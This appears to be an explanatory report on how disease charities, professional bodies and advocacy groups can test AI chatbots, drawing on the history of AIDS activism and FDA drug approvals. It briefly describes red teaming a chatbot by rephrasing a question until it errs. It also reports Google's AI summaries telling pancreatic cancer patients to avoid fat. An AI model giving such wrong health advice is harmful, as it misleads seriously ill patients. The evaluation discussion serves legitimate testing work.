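# Charities, professional bodies and advocacy groups as external evaluators of AI systems

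## What domain groups are and what evaluating an AI system involves

Domain groups are disease charities, professional bodies and advocacy groups, which have expertise in a field of life or work rather than in artificial intelligence. Some have begun to test the AI systems that the people they serve already use, such as chatbots and the AI-written summaries above search results. This is a form of external evaluation, in which people who do not work for an AI system's developer test the system, whether or not the developer cooperates or pays.

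The hospice Dorothy House, in *Pancreatic cancer nutrition* (2026), says people with pancreatic cancer commonly ask whether they should eat a low-fat diet, and answers with an emphatic no. At a webinar for patients run by the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK, *Pancreatic cancer, diet and you*, Woodrow and Begum (2026) gave "Nothing!" as their short answer to which foods to avoid. They listed the low-fat diet among myths that patients may have met online or through AI. Begum is a hospital dietitian, and Woodrow is a specialist nurse on the charity's support line, which speaks with thousands of people, according to the webinar's booking page (Pancreatic Cancer UK, *Pancreatic cancer, diet and you*). AI systems also answer questions about low-fat diets, sometimes wrongly. The Guardian, in *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026), reported that Google's AI summaries had told people with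 pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, though Search Engine Journal notes that Google disputes the reporting.

Cutting out fat is the wrong answer, though it sounds sensible because patients often have greasy stools, bloating and diarrhoea. These symptoms occur because the pancreas no longer makes the enzymes that break down food, and the remedy is to replace them. A low-fat diet doesn't correct the enzyme shortage, and it reduces calories for someone who is probably already losing weight. Woodrow and Begum give a usual starting dose of three enzyme capsules with a meal and two with a snack. Cambridge University Hospitals, in *Pancreatic cancer nutrition activity and improving the way you feel*, tell patients who add fat to their food to take more capsules with it, and to avoid "light" and "diet" products.

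A software tester could find the leaflet in a minute if they had a reason to look for it. The nurse has that reason because people who answer a support line know that patients ask this often and that the right answer contradicts ordinary healthy-eating advice. They also know that a useful reply must include questions about whether the person takes enzymes, how many, at what point in the meal, and whether they also have diabetes.

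### Whom the groups answer to

A disease charity is accountable to patients, their families and its donors. It knows what people ask, how they word their questions, and what they did with the answers. Much of this is lived experience, meaning what people learn by having a condition or caring for someone who has it. Pancreatic Cancer UK hears about it through its support line and its peer groups on WhatsApp and Facebook. This sample does not represent all patients, since many never call a charity or join a group.

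A professional body answers to its members. It knows the standard a competent practitioner has to meet, including what to ask before advising, which guideline applies, and when to refer the person to someone else. It can turn that standard fairly directly into a marking scheme for a chatbot. Its members may also fear for their work, which gives the body a reason to want the chatbot to do badly.

Advocacy groups are accountable to their supporters and committed to a cause. They tend to know how the people they defend come to be harmed, and how companies and public offices respond to complaints. It is less clear whether they speak for those people. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995), a study of American AIDS activism, quotes a former activist: "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

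An organisation can fit more than one of these categories. Pancreatic Cancer UK employs nurses, runs patient groups and tries to influence policy. A single charity webinar can draw on professional, scientific and practical, experience-based expertise. Krick (2025), in *Professional Expertise, Scientific Knowledge, Citizens' Insights and Non-Knowledge*, compares these three kinds and asks when claims to experience-based expertise, which has fewer institutions and credentials behind it, deserve trust.

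### Lay expertise, and being able to talk to the experts

Epstein's name for what the AIDS activists acquired is lay expertise. People without scientific credentials gained enough standing that researchers had to deal with their arguments on the merits. Having the disease did not confer that standing by itself, and many of the activists did not have it. Epstein describes four ways in which they built it up:

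- They learned the vocabulary of virology and trial design.
- They established themselves as the voice of the patients whom researchers needed as trial subjects.
- They tied moral arguments to methodological ones, so that a fairer trial was also a better experiment.
- They took sides in disputes that doctors and statisticians were already having.

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, reject the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert, so the phrase suggests that anybody might have expertise. They write instead of "experience-based experts", people with specialist knowledge but no certificate for it, who are found in small groups and not across the whole public. Their distinction between two levels of knowledge is more useful here. Contributory expertise is enough to add something to a field, while interactional expertise is enough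 to hold an interesting conversation with the people who work in it, but not to do their work.

Their main case comes from Cumbria in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident contaminated the hill pastures. The sheep farmers knew how their animals and the rainwater behaved on those hills, and in some respects knew more than the government's scientists. They had little influence because they could not put what they knew in the scientists' terms, and the scientists seemed reluctant to learn from them. Collins and Evans conclude that two bodies of knowledge can be combined if one side has interactional expertise in the other's field, but that side is then responsible for combining them. A group without that expertise needs a go-between who has it.

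A charity that wants to test a chatbot may have a helpline nurse who can contribute to the care of pancreatic cancer but doesn't know how to sample a chatbot's answers. An AI engineer is likely to be in the reverse position. The nurse does not have to become an engineer, but someone has to be able to talk to both. If that person works for the developer, the developer decides whether and how the nurse's knowledge is used.

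Collins and Evans also distinguish expertise from having a stake. They imagine that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained the owners' rights but none of the expertise, which would have stayed with the farmers. An advocacy group can likewise have a strong claim to be heard because a product harms its members, but no special knowledge of how to test it. Collins and Evans argue that scientists outside their own speciality have no more technical authority than any other citizen. That applies to a machine-learning researcher who judges dietary advice and to a medical college that makes pronouncements about machine learning.

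Epstein found that activists who had mastered the science moved closer to the researchers' outlook, and that a gap opened inside the movement between the "lay expert" activists and the "lay lay" ones. A charity's one AI-literate employee could likewise move closer to AI researchers' outlook and away from that of their colleagues.

### Kinds of testing

Tests of AI systems differ in who chooses the questions and who decides what to publish. In developer testing, the company does both. In contracted testing, the company pays or invites outsiders, who work on agreed terms. In independent testing, outsiders choose the system, the questions and the publication date, often with no more access than any customer has. Contracted and independent testing both count as external evaluation, although contracted testers have much more to lose if they displease the company.

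Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find faults, rather than to measure how common they are. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. A nurse who rephrases the low-fat question twenty times until a chatbot gets it wrong is red teaming. The wrong answer proves that the fault exists, but not whether one patient in three will encounter it or one in ten thousand.

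The nurse needs a benchmark for that. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or conversations, with a scoring method, that testers run in the same way on several systems. Scoring usually depends on a rubric, the written criteria for marking an answer. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* (2026), a small example, put four patient questions about each of 20 cancer drugs to two chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, and compared the replies with fact sheets from a specialist advice centre. Mean accuracy was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. These high scores are a reason not to conclude too much from one bad answer about dietary fat. But the accuracy score covers only statements that had a counterpart in the fact sheets. Completeness needed a separate score because a reply could leave out a warning without losing accuracy.

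An audit checks a system, and often the organisation behind it, against a stated standard such as a law or a professional code. Auditors usually want documents and internal records as well as the system's answers, so they depend more on the company's cooperation.

Monitoring continues after release because products change and users do unexpected things. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testing beforehand cannot anticipate every problem. Developers can monitor a system through usage data, the records or statistics of how real people use it, which outsiders seldom see. A helpline can provide rougher evidence, because some callers will repeat what the chatbot told them.

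### The model and the product around it

Evaluators can apply all of these methods to either a model or a deployed system. A model is the trained component that produces the text. A deployed system is the product as the public uses it, including its filters, the company's standing instructions to the model, its search tools and the user's account settings. Google's health summaries, for instance, depend on which web pages the search finds as well as on the model that condenses them, and patients never use that model on its own.

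Researchers often test through an API, which lets developers send requests directly to a model without the consumer app. This makes a test easier to automate and repeat, but it can also bypass the filter or instruction that shaped the answer a patient saw. This is one of several ways a tester's level of access limits the findings. Domain groups start from what their callers saw, so they usually need to test the deployed system.

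Specialists already disagree about this. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the flaws of models and neglecting the systems and people around them. They want mixed teams, including specialists in the field of use, to examine a product from its inception, when they can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all. An outside charity generally arrives after release, so it can't do most of this work unless the company invites it in earlier. But the disagreement gives domain groups an opening like the one used by the activists Epstein describes, because some AI experts already hold the position that suits them.

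### What developers and outsiders test now

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the broadest count so far. They gathered 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. They scored how much detail each source gave on each of seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result and its context. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

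| Kind of impact | Developers' release reports with no evaluation | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups of people | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

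A third-party source that covers several models counts several times in the right-hand column.

The two averages make the gap look wider than it is. Developers scored zero for every subject they did not cover, while subjects that a third party did not cover were left out of its average. Without those zeros, the developers' average is roughly 1.8, based on the counts Reuel and colleagues publish. The third-party papers had also all been peer reviewed, which pushes authors to describe their methods. Third parties probably still report in more detail after correcting for both factors, but Reuel and colleagues did not assess whether anybody's tests were sound.

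Many outside evaluators test AI systems for sensitive content, which they can do by typing in prompts. They have no evaluations of how moderators are treated, because only the company has that information. Developers' own reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined over time, and one interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

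Domain groups barely appear here, partly because of how Reuel and colleagues designed their study. They studied models apart from any product, reasoning that testing products takes knowledge of the setting "that base model developers often lack". Charities tend to have that knowledge. None of the seven headings covers wrong advice to a particular kind of patient, so the low-fat question would not be counted no matter how many people had tested it. One interviewee from a non-profit developer did ask for "mechanisms that allow nontechnical stakeholders to translate their experiences", which is close to what domain groups do.

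### Four tests of effectiveness

A domain group can be good at one part of this work and poor at another. Clever red teaming may produce no usable measurement, and a contract with the developer may get faults fixed but make the group reluctant to publish them. Four separate tests distinguish these strengths and weaknesses.

1. Finding faults others miss. The group turns up failures that the developer and general-purpose testers had not found. A fault that any tester would have hit in an afternoon is no evidence of special knowledge.
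2. Sound measurement. Someone else who repeats the work gets much the same result. That takes enough questions, a fair resemblance to what people really ask, a rubric that two markers would apply alike, and a record of which product the group tested and when.
3. Independence. The group chooses its tests, reaches its judgement and publishes without pressure from anyone who stands to gain or lose. A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias any of those choices. Money from a developer is the plainest case, but a professional body's worry about its members' jobs is one too.
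4. Effect on the product. The developer changes the deployed system, and the fault is still gone when somebody asks the same question months later. A report that makes the newspapers and leaves patients with the same wrong answer fails here.

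## How AIDS activists changed drug trials and approvals

In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS and their allies, most of whom had no scientific training, won a say in how researchers and drug companies tested treatments for the disease. Their campaign is the main precedent for a charity or patient group that sets out to judge a technical product, and its results were mixed. The activists helped patients get drugs sooner, but the faster system left gaps in the evidence that some of them then spent years trying to fill.

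### Drug approval and the AZT trial

No company may sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, traces this power to two disasters. In 1937 a medicine that nobody had tested for safety killed 107 people, and from 1938 manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide scandal, Congress also required them to show that it works.

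Proving both took years of human trials in three phases, for which Levi gives typical figures.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Share of drugs that fail here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | What dose is safe? | A small number, usually healthy | 6 to 12 months | 29% |
| II | Does it work? | Several hundred patients | Up to 2 years | 39% |
| III | Do the benefits outweigh the risks over time? | Thousands of patients | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5% |

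The FDA then had 180 days to review the results. Until it approved the drug, most patients could get it only by joining a trial. AIDS drugs were too toxic to try on healthy volunteers, so even Phase I trials used people who were already ill. Patients therefore heard hints that a drug might help years before it could be approved.

The standard way to find out whether a drug works is a randomised placebo-controlled trial. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or an inert placebo, so that the two groups should otherwise be alike, and compare the outcomes. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) describes such a trial of AZT, the first drug shown to slow HIV. In the trial, 145 patients received AZT and 137 received placebo, for a planned 24 weeks. The trial ended early, when only 27 patients had completed the full course. By then, 19 patients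 on placebo had died, compared with one on AZT, and 45 patients on placebo had developed serious infections, compared with 24 on AZT.

About one in seven of the placebo group died within six months, and both sides of the later argument could use that figure. Comparing deaths on the drug with deaths on a placebo had produced a clear answer in months, from fewer than 300 people, but it had also left 137 very ill people without a drug that might have kept some of them alive.

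The FDA's approval of AZT in early 1987 helped to start the conflict over trials, according to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Epstein's history of AIDS research. AZT was weaker than the death count in its trial suggested. It raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, but in those with full AIDS the count was back to its starting level after 12 weeks. It also suppressed the bone marrow, sometimes causing severe anaemia, as *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports. The trial was too short to show that HIV soon becomes resistant to AZT taken alone, as *When to start antiretroviral treatment* points out. Patients who could not tolerate AZT, or whom it had stopped helping, had no approved alternative.

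### How activists learned the science

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, formed in New York in 1987, partly in anger at AZT's price. It was known for street protests and also had a Treatment and Data Committee whose members studied drug trials. One of them, Mark Harrington, had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he would need to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, took home a stack of papers about a foot high on one drug. She understood none of it at first and read it about ten times until she did.

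According to Epstein, these activists typically started with the protocol, the written plan of a particular trial that patients were considering, and worked outwards to the drug's action, the biology of the virus and the committees that ran the testing system. Medical students learn in roughly the opposite order. The activists' approach left gaps in their knowledge, but they could use each thing they learned in an argument that was already going on.

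The activists made mistakes in front of experts. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled a first talk by Harrington so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, though he later considered Harrington an important contributor. Epstein argues that scientists listened to activists because they felt bound by their own rules of debate to answer a sound argument, even from someone with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, as Lein described herself. Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's infectious disease research institute, said some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

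An ACT UP veteran recalls in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that biostatisticians mentored the activists in trial design. One of their best arguments came from inside medicine. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use very similar patients and strict rules to get a clean result, from "pragmatic" trials, which are run under the less tidy conditions of ordinary practice. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, found the distinction in an ethicist's book and passed it on to his readers.

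The activists could add to Feinstein's idea because they knew how people in trials behaved. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an AIDS-related infection, could not join the trial he wanted because he had already taken another drug for the infection. His roommate put off all treatment to stay eligible for a future trial. Other patients lied to get in, or secretly took extra medicines once enrolled. The strict rules were supposed to produce clean data, but they were helping to make it less reliable because patients were desperate and well informed enough to get around them.

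### The FDA protest and the research agenda

On 11 October 1988, ACT UP brought more than 1,000 protesters to the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. In an interview for *AIDS Activists Pave the Way* (Highleyman, 2021), Gregg Gonsalves, a veteran of the movement, recalls a belief that the FDA was killing patients and only had to go faster. The protest frightened officials. The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, wore a bulletproof vest to a speech a few months later, according to *Thirty Years Later, AIDS Activists Who ‘Seized Control’ Discuss Their Legacy* (King, 2018).

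Crowds could make officials pay attention, but they were no use for explaining what was wrong with the entry rules of a particular trial. For that ACT UP wrote a programme, which it took to the international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989 and revised that September. ACT UP's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989) opens with 12 principles. Among the demands were these:

- People with AIDS and their advocates should have full votes on every committee that chose, designed or approved AIDS trials.
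- Trials should admit women, drug users, prisoners, people of colour and others whom researchers had tended to leave out.
- Participants should be free to take medicines that prevent the infections AIDS brings.
- Researchers should compare new drugs with existing treatments, or with each other, instead of with placebos, and should measure something short of death.
- Researchers and companies should list every trial in a public register.

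ACT UP estimated that only about 7,000 Americans, under 0.5% of those with HIV, had ever joined a trial, so its complaints about access had some merit. Its case against placebos was weaker. It compared placebo trials to Russian roulette and argued that they gave poor data because participants took other drugs outside the trial. But without a placebo group, researchers who compare two untested drugs and find no difference can't tell whether both work or neither does. The AZT trial had avoided this problem by giving some participants a placebo.

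The programme also named six drugs that ACT UP wanted released immediately, including ddI, which helped patients, and ddC, which Harrington later called "a rotten drug".

Activists got many of the changes they demanded. Epstein records that they became full voting members of the committees overseeing government AIDS trials, and sat on FDA advisory panels, hospital ethics boards and drug companies' community boards. They also won broader entry rules for trials and permission for participants to take other medicines.

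### Trials that the community ran itself

Patients' groups and local doctors also tested a treatment they had chosen themselves. *Pneumocystis* pneumonia was a common and dangerous complication of AIDS, and pentamidine, inhaled as a mist, looked like a way to prevent it. The Community Research Initiative in New York and the County Community Consortium in San Francisco ran trials outside the federal programme. According to ACT UP, these trials cost a fraction of what federal trials did, and their data led to the early release of aerosolised pentamidine and a recommendation for full approval.

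ACT UP wanted more government money for these groups, so it had a reason to flatter them. But Levi also reports that activists had been right about the drug. The drug was also well suited to the groups' trials, because a local doctor doesn't need a research laboratory to record whether a patient develops pneumonia. The same network would have found it harder to test a drug whose benefit was small and slow to appear. ACT UP also argued that prevention trials need not be randomised, which was risky advice because patients who seek out a preventive drug may differ from those who do not.

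### The parallel track

Most AIDS patients would never get into a trial, whoever ran it. In 1987 the FDA clarified its rules for the "treatment IND", a permit to give an experimental drug to desperately ill people before approval. Activists complained that the FDA wanted almost as much proof for this permit as for approval itself. In April 1988 ACT UP's committee presented government researchers with a different plan, the "parallel track". It would let people who could not join a trial and had no reasonable alternative take the drug while the trial of its effectiveness went on.

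Fauci at first held the usual scientific view that only controlled trials could show whether a drug worked, and that nothing should compete with them. Levi credits Fauci's change of mind to long conversations with ACT UP and with Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco group. Fauci came to think that early access need not harm trials if it was only for people who could not enter them. He thought it might even help trials, because patients with another way to get a drug would have less reason to join a trial and then break its rules. He endorsed early access in a speech in June 1989 without warning the FDA, most of his own researchers or his superior.

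That August, 15 AIDS organisations put a joint proposal to an FDA advisory committee. A drug would qualify once researchers had found a tolerably safe dose and some preliminary evidence that it worked. Patients would qualify if, for example, they could not tolerate the standard treatment, were getting worse on it, or lived too far from a trial.

Researchers objected that people joined trials mainly to get the drug, so offering it elsewhere would leave the trials short of patients. Robert Schooley, a Boston doctor, warned that Phase I studies could miss serious side effects and had already done so with several AIDS drugs. William Schultz, a lawyer for the consumer group Public Citizen, supported the idea but argued that any scheme that would have released laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, was a bad one. Laetrile would presumably have passed a safety trial, though nobody had evidence that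 it worked.

Activists also disagreed among themselves. Some thought patients should be free to take an experimental drug even if they could join a trial instead. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian physicians' group, replied that people choosing among untested drugs would lack the information to choose well.

### ddI inside and outside the trials

ddI put all of this into practice before anybody had settled the rules. A relative of AZT, it was the next drug of its kind to get through Phase I, and after encouraging early results at the Montreal conference people described it as AZT "without tears". ACT UP knew that high doses had caused nerve damage and inflammation of the pancreas, but called these effects reversible. Wider use showed that the pancreatitis was occasionally fatal.

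ACT UP began talks with the manufacturer, Bristol-Myers, and the FDA in June 1989. The company had no legal duty to release anything. Both it and the FDA preferred a narrow release, while the activists wanted ddI for anyone prepared to take an informed risk. In late July all the parties met together for the first time, in New York. The FDA normally held such discussions with the manufacturer alone. The activists brought community doctors, and Levi thinks officials needed to hear from fellow physicians to be convinced. The parties agreed to offer ddI to people with "no other options" and spent the next two months defining that phrase.

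The government announced the result on 28 September:

- Three Phase II trials, with places for 2,600 patients, would compare ddI with AZT in people new to AZT, compare the two drugs in people who had taken AZT for over a year, and compare doses of ddI in people who could not tolerate AZT.
- A treatment IND would supply ddI to people who could not tolerate AZT.
- A separate safety study would supply it to people who were getting worse on AZT.

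Only people who did not qualify for a trial, or lived too far from one, could use the last two routes. To get a patient in, a doctor only had to contact Bristol-Myers. By late November, early access was booming and the trials were struggling to fill their places. Some scientists said this was what they had feared. Activists replied that the government's trial network had always been slow to enrol people, and Bristol-Myers said its records showed that recipients met the rules. Levi found very little hard data on either side, because nobody had arranged to measure how early access affected trial enrolment.

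About 16,000 people took ddI outside the trials, which Mark Harrington (1996) later called a "giant experiment". The FDA approved ddI in 1991 on slender evidence. After eight weeks, CD4 counts had risen by about 15 cells per cubic millimetre of blood in patients who switched from AZT to ddI, while they kept falling in patients who stayed on AZT. A year later the same trial showed that switching also had a modest clinical benefit.

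By then Harrington had helped to found the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which had split off from ACT UP to concentrate on research. He argues that a much larger trial would have answered the question in six months instead of three years and made the parallel track unnecessary. The reasoning is simple. A trial of this kind compares how many patients in each group die or fall seriously ill, and it cannot give an answer until enough of them have. The expected number is roughly

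N × r × t

where N is the number of patients, r the yearly rate of such events and t the time in years. To cut t from three years to half a year, researchers need about six times as many patients. Six times the 2,600 places in the ddI trials is 15,600, close to the number who took the drug outside them.

That comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because many of those 16,000 could not have taken part. People who could not tolerate AZT could not join a trial that might assign them to it, and people living hundreds of miles from a trial site needed a different kind of trial, not just a larger one. The network was already failing to fill its existing places. Six months also would not have shown whether the benefit lasted, which the AZT trial had failed to show too. Harrington is probably right that a larger trial would have given a faster answer, but some patients would still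 have needed early access.

Bristol-Myers later released the drug d4T through the parallel track, enrolling 27,000 patients and comparing two doses among them. The lower dose proved safer. This suggests a compromise in which early access is designed to produce useful evidence.

### Accelerated approval and ddC

In 1992 the FDA turned what it had done with ddI into a general rule. It proposed the rule in April and issued the final regulation in December, according to slides from the National Academies' *Accelerated Approval Background*. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure such as a CD4 count that stands in for longer life or better health. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Patients get the drug years sooner, but once it is on the market, the company has much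 less reason to finish those trials.

ddC was the first drug to take the new route officially, and it went badly. Activists had campaigned for Roche, its manufacturer, to release it early, and Roche had refused. Thousands of patients bought it from an underground supply instead. When the FDA tested samples, some pills contained no ddC and others ten times the recommended dose, enough to risk permanent nerve damage. The official evidence was not much better. In the one solid study of patients' health, Harrington writes, twice as many people died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use with AZT, largely on the strength of a trial that divided its patients among six small groups. Roche promised follow-up studies and, according to Harrington, never carried them out.

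In 1993 a government-funded trial found no sign that adding ddC helped patients who had already taken AZT. Another trial, Concorde, cast doubt on giving AZT early in the infection. It also cast doubt on whether short-term changes in CD4 counts, which accelerated approval for AIDS drugs was based on, predicted how patients would fare.

Gonsalves, by then in TAG, sat on the FDA panel that reviewed d4T in May 1994. The chair asked an official whether evidence was required for approval, and the official said no. Gonsalves could not bring himself to vote for the drug. He predicted that the company's confirming trial was too small to show whether d4T was better than AZT, and the results proved him right 18 months later.

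### The dispute over saquinavir

Roche was also preparing to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir, a protease inhibitor. This new class of drugs attacked HIV at a different point from AZT and its relatives. Fewer than 300 patients had taken saquinavir, none for as long as six months, and its effect looked about as strong as ddC's.

On 16 June 1994 TAG and three other AIDS organisations asked the FDA not to invite Roche's application for saquinavir yet. They wanted early access for patients, with safety monitoring, and a plan for studying the whole class of drugs. They argued that if the FDA approved saquinavir on so little evidence, no other company would bother to find out whether its own protease inhibitor worked. Roche's record with ddC made its promises hard to rely on.

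Roche faxed the letter to scores of activist groups. Many were furious, because they had fought for years to speed up approval and believed that people with no working treatment could not wait for a perfect trial. TAG's members answered that the activists who came to hearings were unusually keen to try new drugs and had unusually good medical care. They said most people with HIV did not want toxic and expensive pills without clear evidence of benefit. "We were naive," Spencer Cox of TAG told Time that September. "There are standards for a reason." Both sides claimed to speak for patients, but neither could reliably show that it did.

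TAG was now willing to accept placebos. It proposed a study of 18,000 people, lasting two to five years, in which everyone would receive standard AIDS care and half would also receive a protease inhibitor. Unlike in the design ACT UP had attacked in 1989, patients on placebo would keep whatever treatment they already had.

The trials that followed were smaller, but some used the same principle. Harrington says Roche doubled one of its main trials to 3,000 patients in response to TAG's demands. Abbott ran a study that TAG designed, in which patients added ritonavir or a placebo to any available drug of the older type. In early 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA approved it almost immediately. Saquinavir, which the FDA had approved in 1995, also turned out to prolong survival when patients took it with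 an older drug.

Critics could therefore say that TAG had tried to hold back a drug that worked, though nobody knew in 1994 that it did, and ddC had looked about as good. The ritonavir trial is better evidence for TAG, since it produced a firm answer about survival without making patients wait for years. This was partly because ritonavir was powerful and the patients were very ill. A trial of a weaker drug in healthier people would have taken longer, and the choice between speed and evidence would have been harder. By September 1995 another TAG founder, Peter Staley, was urging an FDA panel to be careful about both approvals and early access, in a speech that TAG published in *Kiss My Access* (Staley, 1995).

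### The case that officials drove the reforms

Much of the history above comes from activists or interviews with them. Messner (2008), drawing largely on FDA records in *Fast Track*, argues instead that the ideas behind the AIDS reforms had been circulating since the 1960s and 1970s. Doctors had been giving unapproved drugs to some patients informally since the late 1930s, and the National Cancer Institute had its own early-access scheme.

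The FDA's cancer advisers had also been relaxing the standard of proof before the 1992 rules, independently of ACT UP. They recommended ifosfamide based on results from 13 patients with testicular cancer in a trial with no comparison group. In 1990 they backed fludarabine, a leukaemia drug, based on two small studies that could not measure its effect on survival.

The FDA also faced separate political pressure to move faster, because the Reagan administration wanted to lighten regulation for drug companies, according to Stubblefield (2026) in *HIV/AIDS Treatment Regulation*. Carl Peck, the former head of the FDA's drug centre, recalls in Swann's *Interview with Carl C. Peck* that Young was already frustrated in 1987 with reviewers who insisted on placebo trials. Peck and Young chose Ellen Cooper to take over reviewing AIDS drugs. Activists came to see her as an obstacle too, while she maintained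 that the FDA had always been able to release drugs early. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that many activists defended her when she asked to leave the post in December 1990, after an attack from Project Inform over ddI and ddC.

The two sides still disagree. At a reunion in 2018, David Kessler, who was FDA commissioner when the agency wrote the accelerated approval rules, seemed to suggest that the agency would have approved the new drugs in due time anyway. Staley complained to King that Kessler had left out the activists and the parallel track, which ACT UP had designed.

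Messner makes a good case that activists did not invent flexible drug approval, but without them officials might not have applied it to AIDS when they did, or on the same terms. Fauci changed his position after talking to activists, and patients helped to decide who could take ddI. The saquinavir dispute is stronger evidence of activists' influence, because deregulation cannot explain it. TAG asked for more evidence when the manufacturer wanted approval, FDA staff were willing to move quickly and most other activists disagreed with TAG. If Harrington is right that companies enlarged their trials because of TAG, they did so while the political trend favoured deregulation.

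### What made it possible

A company could ignore a demonstration, but it could not sell a drug without FDA approval, so activists knew where and when the decision would be made. Roche opposed early release of ddC for years, then announced its support just before its FDA hearing. Levi suspects that Bristol-Myers also saw an advantage in pleasing the agency that would judge ddI. In the United States, a company can sell a general-purpose chatbot without any such hearing, so a charity that finds a fault needs another way to put pressure on the company.

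The activists also had something definite to examine, because a trial has a written protocol, a fixed number of patients and results that somebody has to report. Gonsalves could tell that the d4T trial was too small because he knew its design and sat on the panel that reviewed the data. Even so, ACT UP complained that companies were hoarding information. A charity can generate its own evidence by questioning a chatbot, but it usually cannot see how many patients have received the same wrong answer.

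The activists had unusually good scientific help and more support than most disease charities could count on. Statisticians taught them, and community doctors came to their meetings. Epstein notes that the gay communities behind the movement already included doctors, scientists and people with money and political connections.

Many of the activists were ill or were watching friends die, which explains why people with no scientific background would read a foot-high stack of immunology papers. It also gave them power, because researchers could not run trials without patients who were willing to join and follow the rules. AI developers do not depend on people with any one disease in that way. Being so close to the disease also had drawbacks. One of the ddI negotiators wondered whether changes to the protocols were good policy or simply met his own medical needs. The group of expert activists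 was always small, and illness, death and exhaustion kept shrinking it.

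## Patient groups, industry money and disputed drug approvals

By the 2010s patients sat on the FDA's advisory committees and met its officials, so they no longer had to surround its headquarters to get a hearing. Many belonged to organisations with paid staff and drug-company donors. Records of the decision on eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease in boys, show in unusual detail how patients used that position. The FDA's senior scientists argued over whether to approve the drug in 2016, and the agency published their memos.

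### Patients' formal roles at the FDA

In *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, the FDA's acting chief scientist, Borio (2016), cites a 2012 law that required the agency to seek patients' views during drug development. The law allowed patient representatives to join the FDA's meetings with companies as special government employees. It also required the agency to explore ways of finding representatives with little or no financial interest in the industry.

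Patients can also take part in advisory committees, the panels of outsiders that vote on difficult applications. The FDA's *Briefing Memo for New Drug Application (NDA) 206488* describes a committee for eteplirsen made up of representatives of the patient community and specialists in the disease, neurology, trial design and statistics. The patient representatives could vote, while other patients and relatives could only speak at the public hearing.

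This leaves open which questions patients should answer. A boy's parents know better than a statistician what another six months of walking is worth to him, and whether he can tolerate a weekly infusion. They are much less able to judge whether the drug will give him those six months, which was the question that divided the FDA.

### A trial of 12 boys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. A faulty gene leaves the boys' muscles with almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. They lose the ability to walk and die of heart or breathing failure, usually before 40. In 2016 they had no approved drug for the disease, although doctors believed that steroids delayed the loss of walking by several years.

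Eteplirsen, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, causes muscle cells to skip exon 51, one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions. In about 13% of patients, this should let the cells make a shortened dystrophin like the one in Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease.

Sarepta's main study had 12 boys. For 24 weeks, four took a lower dose, four took a higher dose and four took a placebo. Then all 12 took the drug. The main test was how far they could walk in six minutes, and at 24 weeks the drug had made no detectable difference. Sarepta also compared the 12 with 13 untreated boys from past records, according to BioCentury's *FDA panel doubts Sarepta has shown eteplirsen's efficacy* (2016). Boys who join a trial may differ from those who do not, and a walking test depends partly on effort. Ellis Unger, who ran the FDA office responsible for the drug, concluded that after about three and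 a half years the treated boys were declining much as untreated boys do.

That left accelerated approval, which required an effect on a surrogate endpoint that was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Everyone at the FDA agreed that dystrophin was a sensible surrogate, since the lack of it causes the disease, but they disagreed about whether the drug produced enough of it.

Laboratories measured dystrophin in two ways. They stained a slice of muscle and counted the fibres that contained any dystrophin, and they used a Western blot to measure the amount of dystrophin.

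| Source of the figure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Article about the main study, 2013 | Fibres with any dystrophin | 23% of normal |
| Sarepta's count after 180 weeks | Fibres with any dystrophin | 17.4% of fibres, against 1.1% in untreated samples |
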